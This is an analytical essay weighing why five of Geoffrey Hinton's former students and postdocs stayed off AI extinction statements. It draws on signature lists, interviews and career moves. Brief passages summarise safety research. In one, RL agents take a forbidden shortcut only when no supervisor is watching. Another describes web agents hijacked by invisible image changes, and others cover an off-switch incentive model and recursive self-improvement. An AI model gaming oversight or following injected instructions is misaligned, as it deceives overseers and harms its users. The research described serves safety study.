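The October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list has several hundred names and ends with a "Show More" button, so it may leave out some signatories. The version from 31 May 2023, a day after the release, includes Sutskever but not Osindero. The names run in almost the same order in both versions, and in the later one Osindero appears between two people who were next to each other in the earlier one. The organisers were therefore inserting late signers among the existing names, and a late signature from Mnih or Ba could well have appeared in the visible part. The organisers did not keep job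 titles current. The October 2024 copy still lists Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, though he had left the company that May. The list also does not show whether the signatories would sign again.

### The statements of 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement went much further than the pause letter. Signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. Hinton signed. The institute counted 106,385 signers at one point and 134,015 later, so AI researchers can only be a small fraction of them.

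A researcher could think extinction is a real possibility and still reject a ban, perhaps because he expects some countries to ignore it or wants the medical benefits of better AI soon. Not signing the call for a ban is therefore weaker evidence that someone is unconcerned than not signing the extinction statement. Signing the call would be strong evidence of concern, because few people who dismiss the danger would ask governments to prohibit the technology.

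The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from staff at AI companies, which affects which of the five could be expected to sign it. Ba had left xAI five months earlier, and Salakhutdinov's main post is at a university. The other three had company jobs that summer if Mnih and Ghahramani were still at Google DeepMind and Graves was still at InstaDeep.

### Sixteen people Hinton trained

The five look less unusual when compared with other people from the same laboratory. The table below covers 16 living people who took a doctorate under Hinton, studied with him or were postdocs in his group. They are the five and eleven others with well-known careers in the field. The table omits Sam Roweis because he died in 2010, before any of the statements. The names were chosen before the signatures were counted.

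The table leaves out the pause letter and the statements of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show who signed them. The two 2015 columns cover only the short lists of prominent signers, so a dash there means very little. The 2017 column covers the full list, and the 2023 column covers the October 2024 copy down to its button.

| Person | Tie to Hinton | Robust AI letter, 2015 (short list) | Weapons letter, 2015 (short list) | Founders' letter, 2017 | Extinction statement, 2023 |
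|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volodymyr Mnih | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Alex Graves | Postdoc | – | – | – | – |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Postdoc | – | – | – | – |
| Ruslan Salakhutdinov | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Jimmy Ba | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | Doctorate | Signed | – | – | Signed |
| Simon Osindero | Doctorate | – | – | – | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Postdoc | Signed | Signed | – | – |
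| Radford Neal | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Richard Zemel | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Brendan Frey | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Yee Whye Teh | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Andriy Mnih | Doctorate | – | – | – | – |
| Alex Krizhevsky | Graduate student | – | – | – | – |
| Peter Dayan | Postdoc | – | – | – | – |
| Max Welling | Postdoc | – | – | – | – |

Eight people outside the five also signed none of these statements. Some of them may have discussed extinction in interviews or papers, so not signing doesn't mean they were silent. Mnih and Teh have the same signing record, as do Graves and Dayan, so these lists don't explain why the five seem especially quiet.

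Two of the 16 signed, but that share isn't a reliable rate for everyone Hinton trained. The 16 include the five, who were chosen because they seemed quiet, and Sutskever and LeCun, who are famous partly for their opinions. The 38 people with completed doctorates on Hinton's curriculum vitae are a fairer base, and at least two of them, Sutskever and Osindero, signed the extinction statement. That count is as consistent with a worried group whose members rarely sign statements as with a mostly unworried one.

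### Sutskever and LeCun

Both men have taken public positions on AI risk, so their signatures add little evidence of their views. Sutskever signed the extinction statement as OpenAI's chief scientist. Five weeks later, he and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, announced a team devoted to controlling AI much smarter than people. They wrote that such AI could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even its extinction, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build a superintelligent system and make it safe. He agrees with Hinton about the stakes and still works on the technology, so Mnih or Ghahramani could also agree with Hinton and stay in AI without contradiction.

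LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, responded to the extinction statement the day it came out. He wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought it was premature to discuss making such machines safe before anyone had a basic design for one as capable as a dog. His central disagreement with Hinton is partly about timing. If nobody can know what dangerous AI will look like, safety researchers have little specific to work on now. Hinton thinks present systems are already close enough to the dangerous kind for the work to be urgent.

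The Decoder noted that LeCun and Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, were both absent from the extinction statement. It also mentioned Meta's policy of releasing its models openly, which would be harder for a company to defend after agreeing that AI might cause extinction. But Meta's interests cannot fully explain LeCun's position, because he has argued for it in detail under his own name. Two Meta employees, a research scientist and a marketing director, eventually signed.

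LeCun signed both 2015 letters, so he does not avoid petitions in general. He knew about the extinction statement and said why he disagreed with it. There is no comparable record of whether the five had heard of the statement or why they did not sign it.

### Colleagues who signed

Google DeepMind clearly had not forbidden its staff to sign in 2023, so a ban does not explain why a researcher's name is missing. About 60 people on the October 2024 list gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, including Hassabis, its chief executive, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, was on the list within a day, and the Google vice-presidents Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias joined later. Ghahramani was a vice-president too, so his rank alone would not have stopped him.

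Some of the signers had worked closely with people who did not sign. Hassabis, Shane Legg and David Silver co-wrote Mnih's 2015 paper on Atari games. Silver and Timothy Lillicrap wrote a 2016 paper with Mnih and Graves on training agents by running many copies of a game at once. Gregory Wayne, one of Graves's two co-authors on the Neural Turing Machine, signed as a research director. Osindero, like Mnih, earned a doctorate under Hinton and then took a job at DeepMind. Mnih very likely heard of the statement.

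Most of Google DeepMind's staff did not sign the statement, though, even if they had heard of it. Suppose the laboratory had 2,000 employees and half were worried about catastrophic risk. If 60 of the worried employees signed, that would be about 6% of them, and learning that a particular employee had not signed would lower the chance that he was worried from 50% to about 48%. The organisers probably approached famous researchers more often than junior ones, so not signing should lower that chance further for Mnih or Ghahramani, but nobody has published whom the organisers approached.

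Of the five former students and postdocs, Ba had perhaps the most chances to sign, since he had colleagues who signed at both the University of Toronto and xAI. Besides Hinton, five computer science professors in Ba's department at Toronto had signed by 31 May 2023: Sheila McIlraith, Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud, Chris Maddison and Florian Shkurti. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two founders of xAI, which Ba helped to start in 2023, were on the October 2024 list. The list does not date their signatures, but neither man was on the 31 May 2023 version, and both gave their title as co-founder of xAI, which announced itself publicly that July. Hendrycks, whose organisation ran the statement, advised xAI from the start.

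But two of xAI's twelve founders is a small minority, and Musk himself is missing from the October 2024 copy. He had signed the pause letter and both 2015 letters, and had been warning about AI for years. His absence does not show that he was unworried, so Ba's does not show much either.

The comparison is less useful at Carnegie Mellon, because most of Salakhutdinov's colleagues there are also missing from the October 2024 list. Three Carnegie Mellon professors are on it: Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who also works at Oxford; Norman Sadeh, who runs a programme on privacy engineering; and Tae Wan Kim, who teaches business ethics. None of them gave the machine learning department, where Salakhutdinov works, as an affiliation. Tom Mitchell, who signed both 2015 letters as head of that department, is not on the list either.

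Graves's position is the hardest to determine. By August 2023 he was publishing from Nnaisense, a Swiss company whose president was Jürgen Schmidhuber, his former doctoral supervisor. Schmidhuber signed the founders' weapons letter in 2017 but told journalists in 2023 that people should not fear AI. Graves later worked at InstaDeep, whose chief executive, Karim Beguir, signed the extinction statement some time after the day it was released. Graves's own name is not attached to either position.

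### What a missing signature leaves open

Nobody outside the Center for AI Safety knows whether any of the five received an invitation. This matters less because the form stayed open after the launch, and Osindero, Lillicrap, Wu, Babuschkin and Beguir all signed after the first day. But most people probably forget an open letter once it leaves the news, and someone who means to sign has no particular day to do it when the form stays open for a year.

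A researcher may also have seen the sentence and disliked its wording. Someone could take AI risk seriously but think the comparison with nuclear war is careless, or worry about AI-designed pathogens but find the word "extinction" too strong. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just urged the US Senate to regulate AI more strictly, was not among the signatories at launch. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who did sign, wrote afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction", which he did not think AI threatened. His signature could lead readers to overestimate his concern, just as Hinton's absence from the pause letter leads them to underestimate his.

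Some people never sign petitions, while others seem to sign them habitually. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, appears among the signers in a repost of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and again on the extinction statement. Tom Schaul of DeepMind signed the 2015 letter on robust AI and the extinction statement. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Rif Saurous of Google signed the extinction statement and are both listed on the *Individual Signatories* page of a separate call for international "red lines" on AI. If someone is absent from several lists, each further absence therefore adds less evidence than the first.

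Some researchers may have stayed off the extinction statement because they dislike signing petitions. The autonomous weapons letter can test for this, because many AI researchers supported its request whatever they thought about extinction. If one of the five signed the letter, he is willing to sign petitions, and his absence from the extinction statement counts for more. If he did not, dislike of petitions remains a possible reason for both absences. LeCun signed the letter but not the extinction statement. Checking the five would require searching all 3,462 researchers on the weapons list and confirming their affiliations, because the dozen names usually quoted are mostly heads of laboratories and past presidents of scientific societies.

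The founders' letter of 2017 can stand in for part of that test because its complete list of signatories is short. Only people who had started companies could sign. Ghahramani was eligible as a co-founder of Geometric Intelligence but did not sign, while Marcus, another of its founders, signed in that capacity. This is weak evidence that Ghahramani avoids petitions, because Legg and Sutskever are also missing from the list and both signed the extinction statement six years later. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, for which Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman signed, and Sutskever could have signed for DNNresearch or OpenAI.

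Even a clear result from the weapons letter would change the estimate only slightly. Suppose that 40% of worried researchers refuse all petitions and the rest have a 30% chance of signing the extinction statement. Then 18% of worried researchers would sign, and a missing signature would lower the chance that someone was worried from 50% to 45%. If a search showed that Mnih signed the weapons letter, he could not be a refuser, and the chance that he was worried would be 41%.

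## What each researcher has said and published about AI risk

Salakhutdinov is not among the signatories of the extinction statement, but he has discussed the risk it describes in at least two interviews, in 2023 and early 2025. He thinks AI could become very dangerous, but he doubts that it will turn on people and disagrees with Hinton about how worried to be now. The views of the other four are less clear. Ba has forecast that AI will soon improve itself but has not said whether that frightens him. Ghahramani helped run a Cambridge centre on the long-term effects of AI. There is very little evidence of what Graves and Mnih think.

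### Salakhutdinov's two interviews

Salakhutdinov gave the earlier interview to Tencent News, a Chinese news service, after Hinton had begun to warn the public. The English version is a rough translation that misspells Hinton's first name, so its exact wording deserves little weight, but his position is clear enough. He said AI researchers had split into two camps, one expecting great harm and perhaps the end of humanity, and the other, in which he included himself, expecting better medicine and a bright future. He called Hinton the smartest person he had met but did not think AI had reached a stage where people needed to worry.

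His main reason was that models such as ChatGPT predict one word at a time and learn mostly from text. They had little grasp of how the physical world works, which he thought limited how capable they could become, and he expected superhuman intelligence to be a long way off. He also doubted that a model would find patterns in text and then make decisions against humans.

When the interviewer asked whether he understood Hinton's concern, Salakhutdinov summarised it fairly. He said that a person needs about twenty years to become very good in one field, while a digital system can spread its training over thousands of chips and read the whole internet in days. If that continues, superintelligence becomes quite likely and brings risks. Salakhutdinov called this a reasonable argument and did not refute it. He was more troubled by misinformation, since anyone could already fake a voice and would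 soon be able to produce false videos cheaply and in bulk.

A few days before the interview, he had shared a *New Yorker* cartoon of robots enslaving humans, commenting that it basically showed the present situation. He told the interviewer that this was a joke, so the post would have misled anyone who took it as his view of AI risk.

Salakhutdinov sounded more concerned about the future in a later interview with Jacobsen, *Shaping the Future*, for International Policy Digest. The interview is undated but probably took place in January 2025, because the two men discuss Nvidia's recent announcements at the CES trade show and are still waiting for GPT-5. Salakhutdinov said that Hinton and others saw a "non-zero chance these models will become very dangerous", and he agreed. He rejected what he called the Skynet future, after the machine in the *Terminator* films, in which AI systems decide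 they do not need humans and take full control. He added that nobody can predict five to ten years ahead, so people should consider everything.

He did not say what the danger would be if not a takeover. He might have meant people using AI to cause mass death, which would still be a catastrophic risk, or something much smaller. He also gave no probability, and "non-zero" could mean anything from one in a million to Hinton's 10%.

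The transcript has probably lost a "not" from a sentence in which he seems to predict that AI will probably reach the point of existential risk. He is describing the people who disagree with Hinton, so such a prediction makes no sense there. The sentence isn't evidence that he expects a catastrophe.

Salakhutdinov also described asking Hinton why he was so worried. In his account, Hinton wanted some resources to go to safety research, making systems more robust, and understanding AI's effect on jobs. Salakhutdinov agreed and said that safety had never been the priority. The position he attributed to Hinton is much milder than the one Hinton has taken on television. Hinton may have put it more gently in private, or Salakhutdinov may have passed on only the part he agreed with.

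It isn't clear that he became more worried between the two interviews, because in 2023 he was mostly talking about current systems and in 2025 about future ones. But what he said about the technology in 2025 weakened one of his earlier reasons. He expected models to learn from video, images and speech as well as text. He was also building agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a flight, and he said that this brought new risks. An agent can do damage through a web browser without perceiving the physical world.

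In a 2024 paper, he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tested AI agents that use websites by looking at the pages. Attackers could redirect an agent to their own goal up to 67% of the time by making invisible changes to a single image that covered less than 5% of the page. The result fits his view that AI can be dangerous without a machine uprising, because people tricked the agents, which had no hostile plans of their own.

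Salakhutdinov was also cautious about how far AI had come because it was still unreliable. He did not want an assistant that booked one flight in five wrongly. He used the point to explain why AI had not replaced programmers, but it also bears on catastrophe, because a long scheme needs many steps to go right. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row only 11% of the time, but at 98% per step it does so 82% of the time. How reassuring this is therefore depends on whether reliability stays low. He expected progress to hit a ceiling, with the last 10% or 15% being hard, though he admitted he could not tell when or whether AI would get there.

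Both interviewers introduced him as a Carnegie Mellon professor, and both interviews came after he had left Apple. They don't show what he thought, or felt free to say, while he worked there.

### Ba's farewell post

Ba's best-known statement about the future of AI is the message he posted on X when he left xAI on 10 February 2026. He wrote that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" and that the company's mission was to move humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. The Decoder reported that he also forecast that loops of recursive self-improvement would "likely go live" within twelve months. Business Today quoted him as calling 2026 "likely the busiest (and most consequential) year for the future of our species".

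Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Many people who worry about losing control of AI fear this stage most, because there may be little time to find and correct a dangerous fault in one system before a more capable one replaces it. In his post, Ba did not mention that fear, estimate harm, call for caution or criticize xAI. A year can be consequential because things go very well, and elsewhere in the post he looked forward to people with the right tools becoming a hundred times as productive.

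An optimistic reading fits Ba's post better, though some news accounts treated it as a warning. Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* described the post's "forward-looking note", and The Decoder listed the self-improvement forecast among xAI's promising prospects. The warning reading has some basis, since people who fear extinction also talk about the future of the species, and Ba was leaving a company he had helped to found.

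The language is also common among people who are excited about AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict, and that he had been waiting for this all his life. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes this and a similar claim from Musk. Altman also signed the extinction statement, so open delight about fast progress does not rule out concern. A worried founder and an unworried one would be about equally likely to write Ba's post, so it is little evidence of whether he is worried.

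Whether Ba's forecast comes true won't settle the matter either, since someone can expect AI to improve itself and still think it safe. In August 2026, six months into his twelve-month forecast, Axios reported that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement and that humans still chose the research goals. Anthropic was already saying that its model Claude helped to build more powerful AI. If by "loops" Ba only meant AI doing much of the work under human direction, he may have been right already.

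Ba's silence about danger is more interesting because he led research and safety efforts at xAI, according to Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*, a Fortune article. Nolan does not describe the safety work. The failures she lists at the company are near-term harms, such as the chatbot Grok praising Hitler in 2025 and producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework that covers biological weapons and loss of control, but a company's policy does not show what one of its managers believes.

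Igor Babuschkin, one of the two xAI founders who signed the extinction statement, left the company in August 2025 and set up what The Decoder called an AI safety fund and Nolan called a venture capital firm. Ba did not link his own departure to safety in this way. This makes it less likely that Ba left because of safety, but many people who worry about AI change jobs for other reasons. Nolan reported that the exact reasons for the departures were unclear.

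In 2023 Ba also co-wrote a paper with eight others, including Yangjun Ruan and Chris Maddison, on how to find an AI agent's mistakes before it is put to use. Testing an agent on a real bank account or email system is slow and risky, so the team had a language model imitate the tools and respond as if the agent's actions had taken effect. A second language model judged whether the agent had done anything harmful. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way would have been real ones. In 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools, even the safest agent failed in a potentially serious way 23.9% of the time, according to the automatic judge. The typical harms were leaked private data and lost money. The paper deals with severe mistakes by AI but does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

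### Ghahramani in Cambridge and at Google

In January 2016 Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, funded by a £10 million grant, and appointed Ghahramani its deputy director. He said that machines were approaching human ability at tasks such as recognising images, translating and driving cars. He added that people needed to understand where this was leading and to "ensure that research in machine intelligence continues to benefit humanity" (University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016)). He named no particular danger in this statement. Hinton and LeCun both signed the 2015 letter on robust AI, which used similar language, so either of them could have said the same.

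The centre had closer links to work on catastrophic risk than Ghahramani's statement suggests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, helped propose it. According to St John's College, Cambridge's *Johnian to head-up pioneering new research centre*, he wanted the new centre to build on his group's work on the risks of high-level AI and to study them alongside other subjects, including autonomous weapons. The college also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought human-level AI would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The quotation isn't evidence that Ghahramani agreed, but he did introduce Hawking's talk at the launch that October (University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016)).

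Ghahramani had therefore encountered the argument for catastrophic risk years before Hinton began to make it in public. In McGrew's chain of probabilities, this makes it almost certain that he had noticed the question, but it doesn't show what he concluded. He may have joined because he was worried, or because philosophers and social scientists needed a machine learning expert.

The Leverhulme Centre's page about him gives his term as 2016 to March 2021. He was Uber's chief scientist for most of that time. According to a copy of his Wikipedia entry, he joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, in 2020 and later ran it until it merged with DeepMind. For a few months, he worked for Google while helping to lead an academic centre on AI's long-term effects.

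Ghahramani's public work since then has mostly been about building AI. He led a British government review that recommended a large increase in the country's computing power in 2023. In May of that year, days after Hinton's departure from Google became public, Ghahramani wrote the company's announcement of PaLM 2, a large language model. An executive launching a product has little reason to discuss extinction, so the announcement is little evidence of his view of the risk.

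In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's podcast gave him an episode called "The mathematics of AI uncertainty". Moon FM (2026), a podcast directory, lists him there as a vice-president of research at the company, which suggests that he had stayed through the latest changes. The episode's description is about reliability. It mentions AI systems that give wrong answers with complete confidence, and whether a better sense of their own uncertainty is a missing piece in improving them. A conversation of almost 45 minutes could easily include a remark on catastrophic risk that a short description leaves out, so the recording is the obvious place to check next. The Cambridge announcements, the Leverhulme page and MIT Technology Review's biography do not state his position on AI risk.

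### Mnih and Graves

It would be premature to call Mnih silent on AI risk, because his talks, interviews and posts still need a proper search. His reputation for silence rests on his absence from the lists of signatories and on his best-known papers, which are about making agents perform better. His 2015 Atari paper ends with the prospect of agents that can master many different tasks, and it does not discuss what they might do outside a game.

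Other researchers have used Mnih's methods to study safety. In 2017 Jan Leike, Shane Legg and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small grid-like worlds, each testing for a particular fault. In one, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, though its designers never want it to take the shortcut. They tested an agent based on a method Mnih had published in 2016 and another that improved on his deep Q-network. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away, because they lost no points for it then. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used a version of Mnih's 2016 method to train game-playing agents from people's judgements of which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Mnih wrote neither paper, but they show that colleagues were worried about how agents like his might go wrong, and he almost certainly knew this.

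One web search in late 2026 found no statement by Graves about catastrophic risk. That is weak evidence that he has been silent, since he has worked at several companies in different countries. His technical papers don't show whether he is worried or sceptical, because papers on topics such as handwriting recognition don't normally discuss human extinction.

Several others whom Hinton trained have written about dangers without giving a view on catastrophic risk from AI. Richard Zemel co-wrote a 2012 paper on fairness, which proposed that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. In 2020 Peter Dayan and two colleagues trained an AI system to steer people's choices in simple laboratory games, which is relevant to manipulation by AI. Radford Neal's 2006 paper on the Doomsday Argument is about extinction but not AI. The argument claims that humanity will probably die out fairly soon,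 because otherwise our being born so early in its history would be a surprising coincidence. Neal rejected it. For Yee Whye Teh, Max Welling and Brendan Frey, the lists of signatories are the only evidence so far.

### Does building powerful AI show a lack of concern?

Some people build AI even though they believe it might kill everyone. Sutskever is one, and Lila Ibrahim, who signed the extinction statement as a Google DeepMind executive, is another. When a reporter asked her in 2026 about the chance of extinction, she said "it's not zero" and that anything more would be a guess. She also thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about the risk, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and also signed the statement, has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Legg told an interviewer in 2011, a year after he helped found DeepMind, that AI was his number one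 risk for the century.

A worried person can have several reasons for doing this work. He may think that others will build the systems anyway and that it is better if careful people lead. He may believe that safety research needs access to the most capable models, or that medical progress is worth a small chance of disaster. He may also just like the work and the salary. Outsiders may think any of these is a bad reason, but he can hold any of them without believing that the risk is low.

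Job choices could still be weak evidence. Suppose 60% of unconcerned researchers would accept a job at a leading laboratory, but only 30% of concerned ones. Learning that someone had accepted would then lower the chance that he was concerned from 50% to 33%. If 50% of concerned researchers would accept, the chance would fall only to 45%. Nobody has measured these percentages, and the number of signers at the laboratories suggests that plenty of concerned people do accept.

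Mnih joined DeepMind in 2013, when its best programs were learning to play *Breakout*. Someone who took a job in AI then may have started to worry about it later and stayed for any of the reasons above. Hinton himself worked at Google for ten years before he left and began to warn the public.

Leaving a laboratory isn't a reliable sign of concern about AI risk either. Nolan reported that Greg Yang left xAI for health reasons, a month before Ba left. Graves may have moved from DeepMind to a company owned by a drug maker because he preferred the research there, rather than to withdraw from the race to build general AI.

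### Does a paper on uncertainty show concern about catastrophe?

Ghahramani's work on uncertainty could suggest the opposite conclusion, that he has been working on AI safety all along. One of his most influential papers, which he wrote in 2016 with his student Yarin Gal, uses dropout, a training method from Hinton's group that Salakhutdinov helped to develop. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch every unit back on when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani kept switching units off at random and ran the same input through the network $T$ times. If $f_t(x)$ is the answer on run $t$, the network's prediction is the average $\bar f$, and

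$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(f_t(x) - \bar f\right)^2$$

measures how much the answers disagree. A large spread means that the network is unsure. They showed that, under certain assumptions, this approximates the Bayesian calculation that is usually too hard to do exactly. In one test they gradually rotated a handwritten 1 until the network took it for a 5. Its scores for the different digits then varied so much over 100 runs that the answer was clearly unreliable.

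They suggested passing uncertain cases to a person, for example in a post office that sorts letters by postcode or in a nuclear power plant. The power plant example shows that they had serious accidents in mind, but it is not evidence that they fear human extinction. The method works equally well for sorting letters, and banks, hospitals and car makers also want to know when a program's answer is uncertain.

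Graves worked on uncertainty for a different reason. While he was at Toronto in 2011, he published a method in which a network learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. The training balances two costs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[-\ln p(D \mid w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

The first term is the average error on the data $D$ when the weights $w$ come from the learned ranges $Q$. The second grows as those ranges move away from the starting assumptions $P$. A weight that can vary widely without hurting the results can often be removed. Graves wanted smaller networks that made fewer mistakes on new data, and safety was not one of his aims.

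Some safety researchers use a machine's uncertainty about what people want to stop it from escaping human control. In a model that Stuart Russell and three colleagues published in 2016, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth minus 20. Going ahead is worth 4 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the person knows whether the plan is good and stops it only when it is bad, letting them decide is worth 8 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, but only while it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty about whether an image shows a 1 or a 5 gives a network no such reason, because it isn't about what anyone wants.

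The paper on testing agents is even clearer evidence that research topics are a poor guide to beliefs. Chris Maddison and Ba studied the same dangers in it. Maddison had already signed the extinction statement when the paper came out, but Ba never appeared on the visible list, so we can't tell from the paper's subject whether Ba shares Maddison's concern.

### How the five compare

There is no report of any of the five refusing to discuss catastrophic risk. xAI's representatives did not immediately reply when Fortune asked about the staff departures in February 2026, but that silence was the company's, not Ba's. The table sorts the five by the other three kinds of silence where the evidence allows.

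| Person | Evidence so far | Closest kind of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruslan Salakhutdinov | Interviews in 2023 and about January 2025, in which he accepts some danger and rejects an AI takeover | Not silent; his statements drew little notice |
| Jimmy Ba | A farewell post that does not mention danger, and a joint paper on agents that leak data or lose money | Has addressed only nearer harms |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Five years as deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre, and a general statement about benefiting humanity | No statement on catastrophic risk found in Cambridge pages and biographies; the 2026 podcast still needs checking |
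| Alex Graves | Technical papers | No statement found in one web search |
| Volodymyr Mnih | Technical papers | Unknown until someone searches his talks and interviews |

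## How employers and contracts affect what researchers say

The best evidence that a job can change what an AI researcher says comes from Hinton, who told several interviewers that he censored himself while he worked at Google. He also changed his mind about the danger not long before he left, so his louder warnings have at least two causes, and it is unclear from his case alone how much each contributed. The contract terms that reporters have found at AI companies mostly protect business secrets and would rarely stop an employee from saying in general terms that AI might cause a catastrophe.

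### Hinton before and after Google

Hinton talked about AI's dangers during his ten years at Google. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him at a Royal Society conference in London, telling the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, he replied that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

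In March 2023, when Hinton still worked for Google, CBS News asked him whether AI might wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable," he answered, according to Deseret News. "That's all I'll say." He gave notice in April. In early May he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that there was "a significant chance" of it. He did not want to give a number, but when pressed he said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should say 50%. That same week he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the machines might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not", as Courthouse News reported in *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*.

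The May statements are much blunter, as one would expect if his job had restrained him. His argument about control had hardly changed since 2015, but he now thought machines might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". That shorter timeline could also explain the bluntness, because people have far more reason to speak about a danger five years away than one 55 years away, whoever employs them.

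According to Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Hinton's view changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more data. Hinton gave more detail in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post. He had seen Google's PaLM model explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding. He was also trying to run language models on analog hardware, which would use much less energy. Two copies of a digital network can read different parts of the internet and then average their connection strengths, so that each learns what the other learned. Analog devices cannot share knowledge this way because, like brains, they all differ slightly. Hinton concluded that digital systems were billions of times better than people at sharing information and would become a lot smarter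 than us.

Hinton's change of mind and his resignation therefore came within about a year of each other. To separate their effects, we would need people who experienced only one of them. Bengio comes close. He was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant, and he had talked for years about more immediate dangers such as automated weapons and biased data. His concern also grew in early 2023, and he signed the pause letter. Because the new systems alarmed Bengio, who had no such employer to leave, it is more likely that they would have alarmed Hinton wherever he worked, but this does not show that Hinton would have said so as loudly from inside Google.

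Hinton himself gave two reasons for not signing the pause letter. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. His other reason, that China would not stop, would have kept him from signing even if he had already left.

### Why he left

In his earliest explanations for leaving Google, Hinton gave the freedom to speak as a main reason. He told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't discuss AI safety freely "as long as I'm paid by Google," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. On Twitter he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google (DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023)). News reports adopted this explanation. For example, Confino (2024) wrote in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and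 front man of* that he retired to free himself from corporate constraints.

In July 2025 Hinton called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". According to the transcript in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he left because he was 75, wanted to retire and could no longer program well. His wish to speak at a particular meeting only determined when he left. This account differs less than it seems to from the one he gave Lazarus in 2023, when age was already the first of his three reasons. The second was that his praise for Google would be more believable if he no longer worked there, and the third was self-censorship.

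Hinton also said in 2025 that his boss at Google had invited him to stay, do safety research and say what he liked. If so, no rule was holding him back. But he explained that people who take a company's money will inevitably be influenced by its interests, and he told Bartlett that saying things that would damage the company "just feels wrong". This is first-hand evidence of an employer's influence, though it comes from one man judging his own motives afterwards. It also means that researchers may say less even when their company sincerely tells them they are free to speak.

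### His remark about people still in the companies

According to press accounts, Hinton claimed that people at large AI companies play down the risks in public. His words in the July 2025 interview were more hedged. When his hosts asked what the companies were not telling the public, he said he believed that "a lot of the people in big companies, not all of them" understood a great deal about the risks, and he thought that many were "downplaying the risks publicly". He did not name anyone who did this. The only person he named was Demis Hassabis, whom he praised for understanding the risks and wanting to do something about them.

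Hinton had left Google two years earlier, and he did not say whether he was relying on private conversations or a general impression. Bartlett had said something similar a month before, based on his experience of inviting guests. He said people still in the industry would talk to him privately but were less willing to do so openly, perhaps because of their incentives. Hinton replied that he had the advantage of being older and unemployed.

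These remarks make it more likely that some worried employees hold back, but they don't show which ones. Someone who plays down a risk is also still talking about it, whereas Mnih has a reputation for saying nothing. Of the five, only Mnih and Ghahramani may still work for the kind of company Hinton meant.

### Contracts and approval rules

Confidentiality is the most common formal limit, and it usually continues after an employee leaves. It covers unpublished company information, such as internal test results. In 2024 a group of current and former employees wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities and the level of risk, and had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments (Silicon UK's *OpenAI, DeepMind Workers Warn Of AI Risks In Open Letter*). A researcher bound by confidentiality can still say that he fears extinction,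 but he may be unable to describe the experiment that frightened him, which would be the most persuasive thing he could say. Such duties are common in the technology industry, and there is no reason to think that companies had dropped them by 2026.

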